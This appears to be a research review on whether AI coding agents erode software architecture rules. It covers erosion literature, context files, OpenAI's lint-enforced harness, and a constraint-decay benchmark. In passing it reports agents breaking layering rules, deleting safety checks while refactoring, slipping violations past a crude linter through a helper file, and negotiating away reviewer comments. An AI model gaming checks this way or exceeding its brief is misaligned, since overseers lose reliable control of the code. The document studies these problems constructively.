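# Do coding agents preserve the architectural invariants their users care about?

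## Architectural invariants and how software loses them

An architectural invariant is a rule about the structure of a software system that its owners want every change to keep. Most of these rules specify which parts of a program may use which others, or where in the program a certain kind of decision belongs. A program that breaks one can still run correctly, and its users may notice nothing, but the program becomes harder to change. Until recently, only human programmers wrote the code that had to follow these rules, but coding agents now write much of it. Coding agents are language models that read a project's files, edit several of them, run commands and submit the result as a change. We need to know how fast people eroded these rules before we can tell whether agents erode them faster.

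### Modules, imports and layers

A large program consists of thousands of text files. Programmers group these files into modules, each with one job and a limited set of functions (named pieces of code that carry out a task) for other modules to call. In languages such as Python and Java, the folder that holds a module's files is a package. A file that needs code from another package normally names that code in an import statement at the top. For example, the line `from service import bookings` lets a file use the booking code from the `service` package.

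Each import creates a dependency. If package A imports package B, a change to B can force a change to A, and nobody can run or test A without B. The dependency graph has a point for each package and an arrow from each package to every package it imports. An ordinary program can draw most of the graph by reading the import statements, which makes it convenient to study.

Layering divides code into ordered parts, usually with the user interface at the top and storage or hardware at the bottom, and allows each part to use only certain others. It follows the principle of separation of concerns, which means keeping each kind of responsibility, such as display, business decisions or storage, in its own part of the code. A team that achieves this can redesign its web pages without changing the code that calculates prices.

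In *On the evolution and impact of Architectural Smells*, Sas, Avgeriou and Uyumaz (2022) studied a 20-million-line software system in use at ASML, a Dutch company that makes machines for manufacturing microchips. Projects in the higher layers let the user command and configure the machine, and projects in the lower layers control the hardware. Sas and colleagues write that each project "ideally" communicates only with projects in its own layer or below.

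### An appointment-booking service

Take an imaginary service through which a clinic's clients book and cancel appointments on the web. Its code has four packages. The web package receives requests from browsers and builds pages. The service package carries out the steps of each task, such as making a booking. Business decisions live in domain, and data reads and writes the database. The owners have set three rules:

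- R1: of the other three packages, web may import only service.
- R2: domain imports none of the others.
- R3: decisions about cancellation fees belong only in domain.

In the intended design, web imports service, service imports domain and data, and data imports domain so it can turn database rows into appointments. R1 sends every request through one place, where the owners can put checks that apply to all pages. R2 lets a programmer test the clinic's business decisions without starting a database or a web server. R3 ensures that the code calculates what a late cancellation costs in only one way.

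Suppose the owners ask a coding agent for a page that lists a client's upcoming appointments. The agent writes a handler, the function that answers requests for one page:

```python
# web/upcoming.py
from data import database

def upcoming_page(request):
    rows = database.query(
        "SELECT starts_at FROM appointments "
        "WHERE client_id = ? AND starts_at > ?",
        request.client_id, request.time)
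    return render("upcoming.html", rows)
```

The page works and passes all the project's tests, which are small programs that run the code and compare the result with the expected one. They book two appointments, request the page and check that both appear on it. But the import line breaks R1 because it makes web depend on data.

Nothing goes wrong until the clinic starts keeping cancelled appointments in the database for its records, marked as cancelled. Under R1, every page should get its appointments through service, so a programmer adds a filter to the listing function there to hide them. The agent's page bypasses that function, so it still shows clients the appointments they have cancelled.

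R3 can fall without any forbidden import. Say the clinic charges 20 euros for a cancellation less than 24 hours ahead, and an agent has the task of showing the fee before the client confirms. It adds one line to the cancellation code in service:

```python
fee = 20 if hours_left < 24 else 0
```

The line imports nothing, so the dependency graph doesn't change. But it puts a decision about fees outside domain. When the clinic moves the limit to 48 hours and a programmer changes it in domain, the service will quote one fee and charge another.

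R1 and R2 are dependency rules, which restrict which parts of the code may import which others. They are also deterministic rules, since an ordinary program can check them from imports, file locations or syntax. Conformance-checking tools, which compare the dependencies in code with those the design allows, would catch the agent's import of data. R3 is a semantic rule, which means that checking it requires judging what a piece of code is for. A search for "fee" would find the line above but miss the same line if its variable were named `amount`.

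### Erosion and drift

The terms "erosion" and "drift" for this kind of damage go back to Perry and Wolf's *Foundations for the Study of Software Architecture* (1992). They argued that software is expensive partly because systems become brittle and harder to change as they evolve, and they traced some of this brittleness to erosion and drift. Erosion results from violations of the architecture, which they compared to removing a building's load-bearing walls. Drift occurs when people change the system without regard for its architecture, and it loses coherence and clarity. Perry and Wolf wrote that drift leads to inadaptability more than to disaster, but that it also makes erosion more likely, because people violate an obscured architecture more easily.

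The handler that queries the database is an example of erosion. Drift would occur if programmers added a fifth package called helpers, which only service imports, and used it for code with no clear place elsewhere, such as date formatting, reminder e-mails and half of the booking procedure. No rule forbids this. But after a year, a newcomer would not be able to tell where booking code belongs, and a fee calculation in helpers would not look out of place.

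Perry and Wolf also held that a good specification should separate the load-bearing from the decorative and state only the constraints the architecture needs. By default, in their view, the programmer is free to choose the form of anything the architect leaves unconstrained. This is a fair limit on what anyone can demand of an agent. If the clinic's owners dislike how an agent names its files but never cared enough to make a rule about it, the agent has not broken an invariant.

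In 1992, Perry and Wolf wrote that an architectural *style* can be used descriptively, to record an arrangement of parts, or prescriptively, to limit it. Later authors applied these terms to architecture itself. The prescriptive architecture is the structure the owners intend, and the descriptive architecture is the structure the code has. Lenhard, Blom and Herold (2018) describe degradation as a continuous divergence between the two. In the booking service, R1 to R3 belong to the prescriptive architecture, the graph of actual imports belongs to the descriptive one, and the arrow from web to data marks a place where they diverge.

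The meaning of "erosion" has widened as well, and the word now usually refers to the growing gap itself. *Understanding software architecture erosion* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 73 studies from 2006 to 2019 and sorted their definitions. Thirty studies defined erosion as violation of the intended architecture, nine as decaying structure, six as declining quality and three as a system having become hard to change. Some definitions combined several of these.

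Li and colleagues qualify their definition of erosion in two ways. First, the intended architecture is the one the owners want now, which may differ from the one they first wrote down. An agent can therefore break a written rule that the owners have abandoned without violating the intended architecture. Second, a violation that lasts for a version or two is not yet erosion, which requires a downward tendency. Researchers who stop an experiment after a single change can therefore count violations but cannot observe erosion.

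### The record before agents

A large literature documented erosion in human-written systems before coding agents arrived. The trade magazine *Methods & Tools* gives an example of the simplest kind. An early version of one system had well-separated layers. In a later version, the lower layer, ant, had grown and come to depend on taskdefs, the top layer.

*Controlling Software Architecture Erosion* (De Silva and Balasubramaniam, 2012) surveyed the methods researchers had proposed for dealing with architecture erosion and grouped them by whether they minimise, prevent or repair it. It argued that no single strategy can deal with the problem. *Architectural Degradation* (Ahmad, Su and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 108 studies and found 54 metrics and 31 measurement techniques. Most of the tools it found detect problems, but few support continuous repair or prevention.

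Li and colleagues found causes of erosion in 47 of their 73 studies and grouped them under 13 headings. One heading, architecture violation, nearly restates the problem it is meant to explain. More informative ones include deadline pressure, missing documentation, the departure of developers who knew the design, and remaining developers' poor understanding of the intended architecture. The counts record how often authors mention a cause, which is weak evidence of how much erosion it produces. Li and colleagues class six of the 13 headings as technical, including growing complexity and poor design decisions. Three others (lost knowledge, poor understanding and poor communication) concern knowledge that failed to reach the person making the change.

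For *Perceptions of 395 Developers on Software Architecture's Documentation and Conformance*, Melo, Santos and colleagues (2016) surveyed 58 professionals, interviewed 14 of them, and then asked 337 GitHub users from 47 countries whether they agreed with the main conclusions. Of the 58 professionals, 31 did not check whether code conformed to the intended architecture. Among the 337 GitHub users, more than 85 per cent agreed that people rarely use conformance-checking tools, and more than 70 per cent agreed that those who do check usually work without tool support. More than 75 per cent nevertheless thought that architectural violations do harm. Architecture documents, where they existed, were mostly informal, incomplete and out of date.

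One respondent explained the mismatch by saying that everyone assumes the code follows the architecture unless violations cause a visible problem. An interviewee described the architect of a small company, who keeps the design in his head and compares other people's work against it. Only 7.74 per cent of the GitHub users whom Melo and colleagues approached replied, and all had more than 100 followers, so the figures describe a prominent and self-selected group. Less prominent developers probably do not check more than this group does.

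Teams don't always remove the violations they find. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites an industrial study in which teams had removed fewer than half of the detected violations four months later. Architects often changed the model of the design instead of the code.

The best measurements of how long structural damage lasts come from ASML, though they concern architectural smells and not broken rules. An architectural smell is a harmful pattern in the dependency graph that a tool can find without knowing the intended design. Sas and colleagues looked for four kinds:

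- a cyclic dependency, in which packages depend on one another in a circle;
- a hub, a component with unusually many dependencies both coming in and going out;
- an unstable dependency, in which a component relies on many others that are more liable to change than it is;
- a god component, one far larger than the rest.

They ran their detector on successive releases of nine projects between 2017 and 2020, about 35 days apart, and tracked each smell across releases.

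Half of the cycles between components survived for more than 6 releases, or about seven months. The median survival was 9 releases for cycles between files, 19 for god components and 24, or well over two years, for unstable dependencies. Of 15,578 cycles that lasted at least three releases, 43 per cent grew to involve more files or components and 21 per cent shrank. Hubs tended to accumulate functions that other components should have provided, which weakened the separation of concerns that the architects had intended.

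All nine projects are from one company and written in C and C++, and the pattern can differ elsewhere. In an earlier study of open-source Java systems, Sas and colleagues found that more than half of all cycles disappeared within weeks. They also mention an industrial study of four Java projects whose practitioners were unaware of half the smells in their systems.

Agents have to be judged against this human baseline, not against a codebase in which every rule holds, because programmers have also left violations behind and missed old ones for decades. The baseline is rough, however. The surveys record opinions and causes, and the ASML study tracks how long smells last. Neither gives the number of rules that people break per hundred changes, which would be the most useful figure to compare with an agent's. A sound comparison therefore needs human and agent changes to the same systems under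 the same rules.

### Rules, smells and complexity

Researchers who ask whether agents damage architecture measure at least three things. Some count broken rules, some count architectural smells, and some measure complexity inside functions, for instance by counting the separate paths through a function's branches and loops. The booking service shows how much the results can differ depending on the measure.

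| Change to the booking service | Broken rule | Architectural smell | Complexity inside functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A handler in web queries the database | R1 | none | low |
| A line in service works out the cancellation fee | R3 | none | low |
| data imports a date-formatting function from service | none | cycle between service and data | low |
| The fee function in domain grows to forty branches | none | none | high |

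Most designers would rightly see the third change as wrong because it creates a dependency cycle, but the owners never prohibited it. A smell detector reports the cycle because cycles are usually harmful, regardless of what anyone intended. The same detector does not report the agent's handler, because a dependency from the web layer to the data layer does not create a cycle.

Studies of real systems support the separation, with some disagreement. *An Initial Study on the Association between Architectural Smells and Degradation* (Herold, 2020) concluded that fully treating both problems requires complementary methods. *On the correlation between Architectural Smells and Static Analysis Warnings* (2024) likewise reports in its literature review, based on one study, that smells alone cannot explain degradation.

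The link between architectural smells and code smells (lower-level faults such as overlong functions) is more contested. *PHP code smells in web apps* (2021) cites two studies. One compared 19 code smells with 4 architectural smells in Java systems and found no correlation. The other examined 3,073 C# repositories and found that architectural smells correlate strongly with design smells, which are faults in how programmers arrange classes, but most pairs of the two did not occur in the same place.

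Even if the C# result is the better guide, it does little to justify using one measure in place of another. A repository with many badly designed classes may well have many cycles too, but those classes don't show where the cycles are, and neither count shows whether web imports data. Finding that agents write more convoluted functions than people would not establish whether they also break architectural invariants. Similarly, a steady number of cycles after a team adopts agents would not show whether R1 and R3 still hold.

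Research tends to rely on the weaker evidence here because it is easier to collect. Anyone can compute smells and complexity for thousands of public repositories without asking the owners what the design was meant to be. Researchers can count broken rules only if someone has stated the rules, and Melo and colleagues found that teams seldom keep such statements complete and current.

### Coding agents and context files

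Coding agents have given teams a new reason to write down their architectural rules, because developers now hand over whole tasks as well as asking for single lines of code. The agent plans the work, edits the files and opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before it is merged. By early 2026, between 22 and 29 per cent of active GitHub projects showed traces of agent use, according to an estimate that Ghimire and Damian cite.

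An agent starts each session with no memory of the project. Human newcomers take weeks to learn a system by reading code and talking to colleagues, and they keep what they learn. In *We're Drifting Apart* (2024), based on interviews with 11 developers and survey answers from 63, junior developers relied more on documentation while senior ones drew on experience. An agent has no such experience of the project, so it normally starts with the missing documentation and poor understanding that Li and colleagues list among the causes of erosion in human-developed software.

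Context files, which are meant to fill the gap, are text files that the agent loads at the start of each session, most often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. They contain build commands and coding habits, and many also cover architecture. Ghimire and Damian cite a study of 2,303 such files in which 68.1 per cent included something about the architecture. One real file contains the rule "the GUI must not import cmk/base", where the GUI is the part of the program users see. The clinic's owners could write R1 to R3 into such a file in three lines.

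The code may not follow the rules in these files. An agent also takes the existing code as a guide, so once one handler in web queries the database, the next agent to work there will find R1 in the context file and working code that breaks it in the same folder.

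## Three views of what coding agents do to architecture

People disagree about what coding agents will do in a repository that contains both a written rule and working code that breaks it. Some expect agents to copy the bad example faster than any team can remove it. Others reply that people did the same for decades, and expect stronger models and easier refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) to shrink the problem. A third group thinks the outcome depends mostly on whether a program rejects changes that break the rules. These groups overlap, and some of the best evidence for one view comes from people who hold another.

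### Why agents might speed up erosion

*Architecture Without Architects* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents now make architectural decisions and that almost no one reviews them as architectural decisions. In 2022, AI tools completed single lines of code and had little effect on a system's structure. By 2025, agents could build a whole project from one request. A developer who types "a todo app with auth" gets a database, a login system and a way to deploy the program, with no record of why the agent chose them.

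After surveying six tools, Konrad and colleagues describe five ways in which this happens:

- Models differ in how they structure code, so a developer who switches to another model also changes the architecture.
- An agent that divides a job among sub-agents, each working on its own files, draws module boundaries in the process.
- Without explicit rules, an agent falls back on whatever was common in its training data.
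- A project template comes with a framework and a database that its writer picked, and an agent that builds a project from one prompt makes all such choices at once.
- The tool, and not the team, determines how the finished program connects to outside services.

The third view matters most for the clinic's booking service. If the owners never tell the agent about R1, it will structure the code like a typical small web application, and many of those query the database directly from the page handler.

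Konrad and colleagues had the agent Claude Code build a customer-service chatbot three times from different prompts. The first prompt asked only for answers from a list of frequent questions and produced 141 lines of code in two files. The second required replies in a fixed format, so the agent added a format checker, a retry mechanism and a fallback, for a total of 472 lines in four files. The third gave the chatbot three tools, including one for looking up accounts, and produced 827 lines in six files, plus a database. A chatbot that can look up accounts does more than one that recites answers, although Konrad and colleagues call this the same task in different words. They also ran each prompt only once, with one agent, and present the result as an illustration, not proof. It does show how a phrase in a request can lead an agent to add a database that nobody discussed. A follow-up from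 October 2026, *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026), tested two architectures and found that prompts changed only one of them, while an AI reviewer changed both.

Human developers also make poor choices without writing them down. Konrad and colleagues think agents differ because they bundle many choices into one interaction, make decisions in seconds that a team would discuss for days, and leave the reasons buried in the code. An agent can build a system in minutes that takes people hours or days to audit.

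*Beyond the 'Diff'* (Casserini, Facchini and Ferrario, 2026) extends the argument to existing systems. It uses "agentic entropy" for the ongoing process by which agents' changes diverge from architectural intent. The phrase adapts Lehman's older idea that software grows more complex unless people work to maintain its structure. In the paper's example, all database access in a web application must go through one module, and a user asks an agent to speed up the product catalogue with a cache, a store of recent results. The agent puts a database query directly in the code that answers web requests, bypassing that module. The program compiles, passes its tests and runs faster. A reviewer reading the diff, the list of lines added and removed, sees a new import and a query. The clinic's upcoming-appointments page is the same kind of case.

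The first is how little of the code an agent sees. It works within a context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, and opens the files that look relevant. Alenezi (2026) writes in *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* that the model optimises for this local context, which doesn't show properties of the whole system. An agent adding a page to the booking service has good reason to open the web folder and the description of the database, but less reason to open the function in `service` that hides cancelled appointments.

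Within that narrow view, the agent copies what it finds. In *Harness engineering*, OpenAI's account of building a product entirely with agent-written code, Lopopolo (2026) acknowledges that the company's coding agent, Codex, replicates existing patterns, "even uneven or suboptimal ones", and that this inevitably leads to drift.

The agent then runs the tests, which check whether the code works but not whether it is in the right place. A failed test prompts the agent to revise the code, but a forbidden import does not unless someone has written a check for it.

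Reviewers could still catch the fault, but agents produce more code than reviewers can read carefully. Casserini and colleagues call this the reviewer's paradox and expect reviewers to gradually start approving code without properly checking it. They also describe a feedback loop that begins with cognitive debt, their term for developers losing their understanding of how the system fits together when they no longer write or closely read the code. Those developers then notice fewer violations, which leaves more bad code for agents to copy and makes the system even harder to understand.

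*Context Before Code* (2026), a report from two projects, fits part of this account. In those projects, vague prompts often led to code that was correct locally but structurally incomplete. The developers had to audit and enforce boundaries by hand, such as tenant isolation, which keeps each customer's data separate.

The overall argument is still mostly reasoning. Casserini and colleagues ran no experiment, and their caching example is invented. Much of what they describe also fits a new employee, who knows few of the files, imitates the neighbouring code and stops when the tests pass. The clearest difference is that agents make more changes. If people and agents both break a rule once in every hundred changes, a team that merges ten changes a week adds about five violations a year, and a team whose agents merge a hundred a week adds about fifty. Agents as careful as people could therefore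 erode a system ten times as fast, unless teams also remove violations faster.

### Why cheap repair might outweigh the damage

People who are more relaxed about agents think that teams will remove violations faster. The long-lived dependency cycles and unchecked code in human-written systems support their view. Human teams often knew about the damage but left it alone because repairing it was slow and dull, and agents can do that work with little human effort.

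Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, is the bluntest advocate of using agents to improve code. "Shipping worse code with agents is a choice," he writes in *AI should help us produce better code*, a guide chapter from March 2026. He says a team whose code gets worse should find and fix the part of its process responsible. According to a summary on the developer site daily.dev, his reason is that many common repairs are simple in concept but time-consuming, which makes them ideal for agents working in the background. He also recommends ending each project with a review that improves the instructions for the next one.

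Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, extends the argument to whole architectures. In an interview on the Pragmatic Engineer podcast, covered in 龙玥's Chinese-language report *Codex主管Tibo*, he said that a complete restructuring could once take years and that its cost has collapsed. He described maintenance as a tax on keeping a system running. Models can now go through a whole codebase in a few hours to upgrade outside libraries, a job people used to put off because it was no fun.

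Cheap agent labour also lets teams repair problems sooner. Ryan Lopopolo described his OpenAI project in *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, a Latent Space podcast recorded the day after OpenAI released GPT-5.4. In his earlier jobs, teams let build times creep up to a limit, then spent two or three weeks bringing them down. With agents, he said, his team can "constantly be gardening" and keep build times under a minute. Constant repair could also keep the number of forbidden imports near zero.

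Another view is that models will improve. Willison, in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast*, estimates that he no longer types 95 per cent of the code he produces, because the latest models refactor on request faster than he can type. Lopopolo told Latent Space that models had moved on to larger and more complex tasks within a month, and advised listeners not to bet against them. The newsletter Dev Interrupted, in *Scaffolding is coping not scaling, and other lessons from Codex*, reports that Sottiaux's team is removing complex machinery around its models so that agents can work with real autonomy. That change concerns the program that runs the agent, not the dependency rules of the software the agent edits.

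Neither Willison nor Sottiaux compares how often agents and people break rules, so the claim that agents do no worse is so far an inference from how badly people did. Both still think architecture matters. Willison (2026), in *Changes to Writing code is cheap now*, says that new code is almost free but that good code "remains significantly more expensive than that". Sottiaux argued in the same podcast interview that clear boundaries and explicit invariants matter more than before, because they let a team change anything inside one part of a system without disturbing the rest. Once people agree on what a part should do and which invariants it must satisfy, he cares little about the code inside. Chad Fowler, another software developer, likewise argues in *The Phoenix Architecture* (2026) that cheap code, contrary to expectation, is making architecture matter more.

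The weak point is detection. An agent could probably move fifty stray database queries from web to service in an afternoon, but someone first has to know that R1 exists and notice that the handlers break it. If reviewers understand the system less each month, as Casserini and colleagues fear, violations could remain even as repair becomes very easy.

Refactoring can do damage too. Old code often contains ugly parts, such as a delay or an apparently redundant check, that exist for a good reason nobody recorded. Casserini and colleagues warn that agents clean these up without knowing their purpose. Suppose the clinic's booking code checks that a slot is free when the client opens the form, and again just before it saves the booking. An agent told to tidy the code deletes the second check as a duplicate. The tests pass because none of them has two clients booking at the same moment, but a few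 weeks later two people arrive for the same appointment.

### Why enforcement might decide the outcome

The third view is that the agent's habits matter less, because a program can check every change before it enters the codebase. If the program rejects every change in which web imports data, R1 holds however careful the agent is and whether or not a person reads the diff. Alenezi argues more generally that the model may propose any implementation, but only those that satisfy the specification pass validation. He accepts that agents can erode architecture, but attributes the damage to teams that accept code because it appears to work, and "not to AI assistance as such". His paper reviews earlier studies and reports no new experiment.

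Advocates use the word "harness" for what surrounds the model, including the instructions an agent reads, the tools it can use and the checks its work must pass. Osmani's working rule in *Agent Harness Engineering* (2026) is to respond to each agent mistake by building something that stops the agent from making it again. Lopopolo's later guide, *harness-engineering*, treats the model and the coding agent as a fixed black box and improves only the context and tools around them. This approach differs from waiting for the next release in the expectation that better models will solve the problem.

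Sceptics about agents often want the same remedy as the enforcement camp, and differ mainly in how far they trust people to keep up with the agents. Konrad and colleagues propose checks that compare the dependency graph of new code with declared constraints, such as a rule that nobody may add a database without review. Casserini and colleagues would give the agent a machine-readable list of invariants and compare its stated plans with that list, which might catch an intention to bypass an architectural layer before any code is written.

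### OpenAI's product without hand-written code

The most detailed example of enforcement comes from OpenAI, in an account Lopopolo published on 11 February 2026. In late August 2025, a team there started an empty repository and required that no person write any of the code. Codex, running the model GPT-5, produced the first files, including AGENTS.md. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines, all written by Codex, including the tests, documentation and internal tools. Three engineers had directed the agents through roughly 1,500 merged pull requests, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day, and the team had since grown to seven. Hundreds of OpenAI employees had used the product, and the team estimated that building it had taken about a tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand.

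The engineers described tasks, and Codex wrote the change, reviewed it, asked other agents for reviews and revised it until they approved. People could review a pull request but didn't have to. Progress was slow at first, which Lopopolo blames on an underspecified environment. When an agent failed, the engineers asked what capability was missing and had Codex build it.

The team began by putting all their guidance in one large AGENTS.md file. The file took up room that the agent needed for the task and the code, gave every rule the same weight, and soon filled with stale rules that agents could not tell from current ones. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to a folder of design documents. Programs check that the documents are up to date and link to one another, and an agent regularly looks for passages that no longer match the code.

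Lopopolo says that documentation alone was not enough to keep the codebase coherent, so the team built the application on a rigid architecture. It divided each business domain, such as the application's settings, into six layers in a fixed order:

Types → Config → Repo → Service → Runtime → UI

Dependencies may run in only one direction along this order. Code for concerns that affect every layer, such as login, usage measurements and feature flags, may enter a domain only through a single interface called Providers. The rules forbid every other dependency.

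Linters, programs that scan source code for breaches of set rules, enforce the order together with structural tests, which examine how the code fits together and not what it does. Codex wrote these linters as well. Their error messages contain instructions for repairing the fault, which land in the agent's context at the moment it needs them. For the clinic, such a message might read:

```
web/upcoming.py: web may not import data (R1).
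Put the query in a function in service and call it from here.
```

With only the first line, the agent could comply by moving the import to a helper file that web then uses. This would pass a crude check but leave the dependency in place. The second line steers the agent towards the repair the owners want.

The team enforced boundaries and left much of what lay inside them to the agent. For example, Codex had to check the shape of incoming data at the edge of the system, but could choose which library to use. This is close to Perry and Wolf's advice to constrain only the load-bearing parts, although the team also had linters for naming, logging and file size. Lopopolo says companies usually put off an architecture this strict until they have hundreds of engineers, but he considers it an early prerequisite when working with agents.

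Even so, the code deteriorated. For a time the team spent every Friday cleaning up what it called "AI slop", but it could not keep up with the agents. The engineers then wrote down "golden principles", one of which is to use shared helper packages instead of writing the same function again in different places. Background agents now regularly check the code against these principles, update a quality grade for each part of the system and open small refactoring pull requests. A person can review most of these pull requests in under a minute, and they then merge automatically. Lopopolo compares technical debt to a high-interest loan that is best paid off continuously in small amounts.

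The team acknowledges that it does not know how architectural coherence evolves "over years in a fully agent-generated system". Lopopolo also does not expect the agents' degree of independence to carry over to other repositories without a similar investment.

### What the OpenAI account can support

Six days later, Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, published a commentary on martinfowler.com, *Harness Engineering* (Böckeler, 2026). She finds the approach refreshing compared with "just hoping 'better models' will magically solve maintainability issues", but points out that OpenAI has a vested interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. In her reading, all the measures serve internal quality, and verification that the product does what it should is missing. Lopopolo does describe some checks on behaviour, in which Codex runs the application to reproduce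 bugs and to confirm that its fixes work.

Böckeler's doubts about older systems matter more for most readers. The OpenAI team started from nothing and could define its layers before any code existed to violate them. An old codebase may be so irregular that adding a harness isn't worth the effort. Böckeler compares it to running a code-analysis tool for the first time on a project that has never had one and being overwhelmed by alerts. The OpenAI team also worked on its harness for five months, which shows that a harness takes much more than a few files of written rules. In a note she later added to the commentary, Böckeler says that a good harness should direct human input to where it matters most and need not try to eliminate it. The fuller article she mentions there, *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), presents the harness as a way to build enough trust in agents' work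 to supervise them less.

The experiment has no comparison to show whether enforcement decides the outcome, a gap Böckeler doesn't discuss. Lopopolo doesn't report how many violations occurred before and after the linters were added, and OpenAI didn't run a second team with the same agents but no checks. Strict layers, better documents, cleanup agents and several new models all arrived within a few months, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The need for Friday cleanups, and then for permanent cleanup agents, suggests that dependency rules cover only some of the problems. For example, those rules allow a duplicate of an existing helper function if it is in the right layer.

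In January 2026, after the team had moved to GPT-5.2, the rate rose to between five and ten pull requests per engineer per day, Lopopolo told Latent Space. By then most human review happened after the merge. He sampled the code to see where the agents were struggling, much as the technical head of a 500-person organisation might. The application had grown to about 500 packages for a team of seven, which Lopopolo defended as a way to stop people and their many agents from interfering with one another's work.

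Some of what Lopopolo said supports the more worried camp. He had "lost track very often of what the actual state of the code looks like", and the team met for 45 minutes every day to share its understanding of the system. This resembles the cognitive debt that Casserini and colleagues describe, although Lopopolo considers it a reasonable trade-off for speed. The hardest refactorings still took more of his time than anything else, particularly when nobody yet knew what the interfaces should look like. The deepest structural problems may therefore be the first that agents can't easily repair. Repairs also cost money. Latent Space estimates that such a team uses a billion tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure use) a day, at a cost of roughly 2,000 to 3,000 dollars.

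The interview also shows a difference between linters and agents that review code. At first, the agent writing a change complied with every comment from the reviewing agent, and some changes went back and forth without settling. The team then told reviewing agents to lean towards merging and let writing agents postpone or reject their comments. Agents can therefore negotiate over a review comment, which they can't do with a linter, so a breach of R1 could get through as a minor point.

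OpenAI has since used Codex agents to write its ChatGPT advertising product, again with no human-written code, according to InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026), a conference report from November. Brian Yang, whose team built the product, described layers of tests, isolated environments for the agents and reviews of pull requests in batches. He still listed "slop" and unsafe actions by agents among the ways the process fails, and advised other companies to adopt it gradually. Newer models had not eliminated the problem, at least at OpenAI. Both accounts come from the company that sells the agent, and neither covers a system more than a few years old.

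### Questions on which the views part

Most people in this debate would accept that agents sometimes break architectural rules and that checks help. Their disagreements are empirical, and six questions cover most of them.

- Do agents obey the rules in their instructions? If they nearly always do, three lines in a context file would protect R1 to R3, and much of OpenAI's machinery would be an expensive precaution. Lopopolo's experience with written guidance points the other way, but he gives no failure rate.
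- Do agents infer rules that nobody stated? Copying works in both directions. In a folder where eleven handlers call service, an agent that imitates its surroundings will write the twelfth correctly without having heard of R1. The worried camp assumes that agents meet bad examples often enough for imitation to do harm.
- Are the stated rules true? OpenAI's first instruction file went stale within months, and an agent that faithfully follows an abandoned rule moves the code away from what its owners want. Ghimire and Damian test such statements against the code they describe.
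- Does damage accumulate? Casserini and colleagues predict that each violation makes the next more likely. If Willison is right about cheap repair, the number of violations should level off or fall. Only a long series of changes to the same system can separate these predictions.
- Do real projects show it? Faster erosion should leave a trace in public repositories after their owners adopt agents, which is what Larsen and Moghaddam looked for in a study of Java projects. Teams that adopt agents may differ from other teams in many ways, so a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead.
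- Can a machine check the rules that matter? R1 and R2 are easy, but R3 takes judgement. If most costly damage looks like the stray fee calculation in service, a team could enforce every layer perfectly and still charge its clients the wrong fee.

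## Do agents follow architectural rules they are given?

In at least three experiments since December 2025, researchers have given agents an architectural rule and a task, then checked whether the resulting code followed the rule. The rules were much like R1 and R2. Other researchers have tested how agents respond to context files, usually with simpler instructions. None of these studies had people do the same tasks, so the results show how often agents fail but not whether programmers would do better. Newer models have since replaced nearly all of those tested.

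### One web server, more and more rules

In the largest experiment, *Constraint Decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, May 2026) asked agents to write the server behind a blogging site. Every version had to meet the same API contract, which specified the 19 addresses that accept requests and the answers the server must give. Any differences in the results therefore had to come from the other requirements.

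The simplest tasks named only a web framework, a library that handles the routine work of a web server. There were eight of these, four for Python and four for JavaScript. Dente and colleagues then added up to three structural requirements:

- a layered design, with request handling, business logic, data access and data structures in separate folders, and each layer depending only on the one below;
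- a particular database, either SQLite or PostgreSQL;
- a particular ORM (object-relational mapper), a library through which a program handles database rows as objects instead of writing queries by hand.

Tasks ranged from level 0, with none of these, to level 3, with all of them. The ten valid combinations, each used in eight frameworks, gave 80 "greenfield" tasks, in which the agent starts from an empty folder.

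A test suite sent 32 requests to each finished server and made 291 assertions, each checking one detail of a response. Separate programs, called static verifiers, checked the code against the structural requirements without running it. A server that failed a verifier scored zero, however many assertions it passed.

Dente and colleagues ran seven models in two agent programs, Mini-SWE-Agent and OpenHands, three times per task. To save money, they gave GPT-5.2, MiniMax-M2.5 and Kimi-K2.5 only 16 of the 80 tasks. Eight combinations of model and agent program passed more than half the assertions at level 0. Their scores, in per cent of assertions passed, were:

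| Agent program and model | Level 0 | Level 3 | Level 3, ignoring the verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-SWE-Agent, GPT-5-mini | 51.7 | 23.7 | 25.1 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5-mini | 65.8 | 52.2 | 54.7 |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 86.4 | 46.1 | 48.8 |
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 73.0 | 27.6 | 30.0 |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, MiniMax-M2.5 | 88.6 | 58.3 | 58.3 |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 95.6 | 78.6 | 78.6 |
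| Mini-SWE-Agent, Kimi-K2.5 | 85.4 | 53.7 | 53.7 |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, GPT-5.2 | 78.2 | 48.0 | 48.0 |

The average fall was 30 percentage points. Ghimire and Damian cite the same work as reporting a fall of 27 points, but Dente and colleagues still give 30 in the abstract of the October 2026 conference version. Few of the servers were usable. OpenHands with MiniMax-M2.5 passed 78.6 per cent of assertions at level 3, but only 8.3 per cent of its servers passed every assertion.

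The decline was not always steady. GPT-5.2 fell to 27.1 per cent at level 2 and recovered to 48.0 per cent at level 3. Dente and colleagues suggest that, for this model, naming an ORM clarified how the program should access its data. They also advise caution about the exact size of the effect, because the drops varied widely.

The paper measures each requirement's effect by comparing pairs of tasks that differ only in that requirement. Asking for PostgreSQL lowered the score by 19.3 points on average, SQLite by 14.3, the layered design by 9.1, and the ORMs by 1.5 or less. Roughly a third of the 30 points therefore comes from layering, the part that resembles R1, and most of the rest comes from the database. A required database is a weak example of an architectural invariant because it mainly gives the agent more to build. Without that requirement, an agent could keep the articles in the program's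 memory and never write a query.

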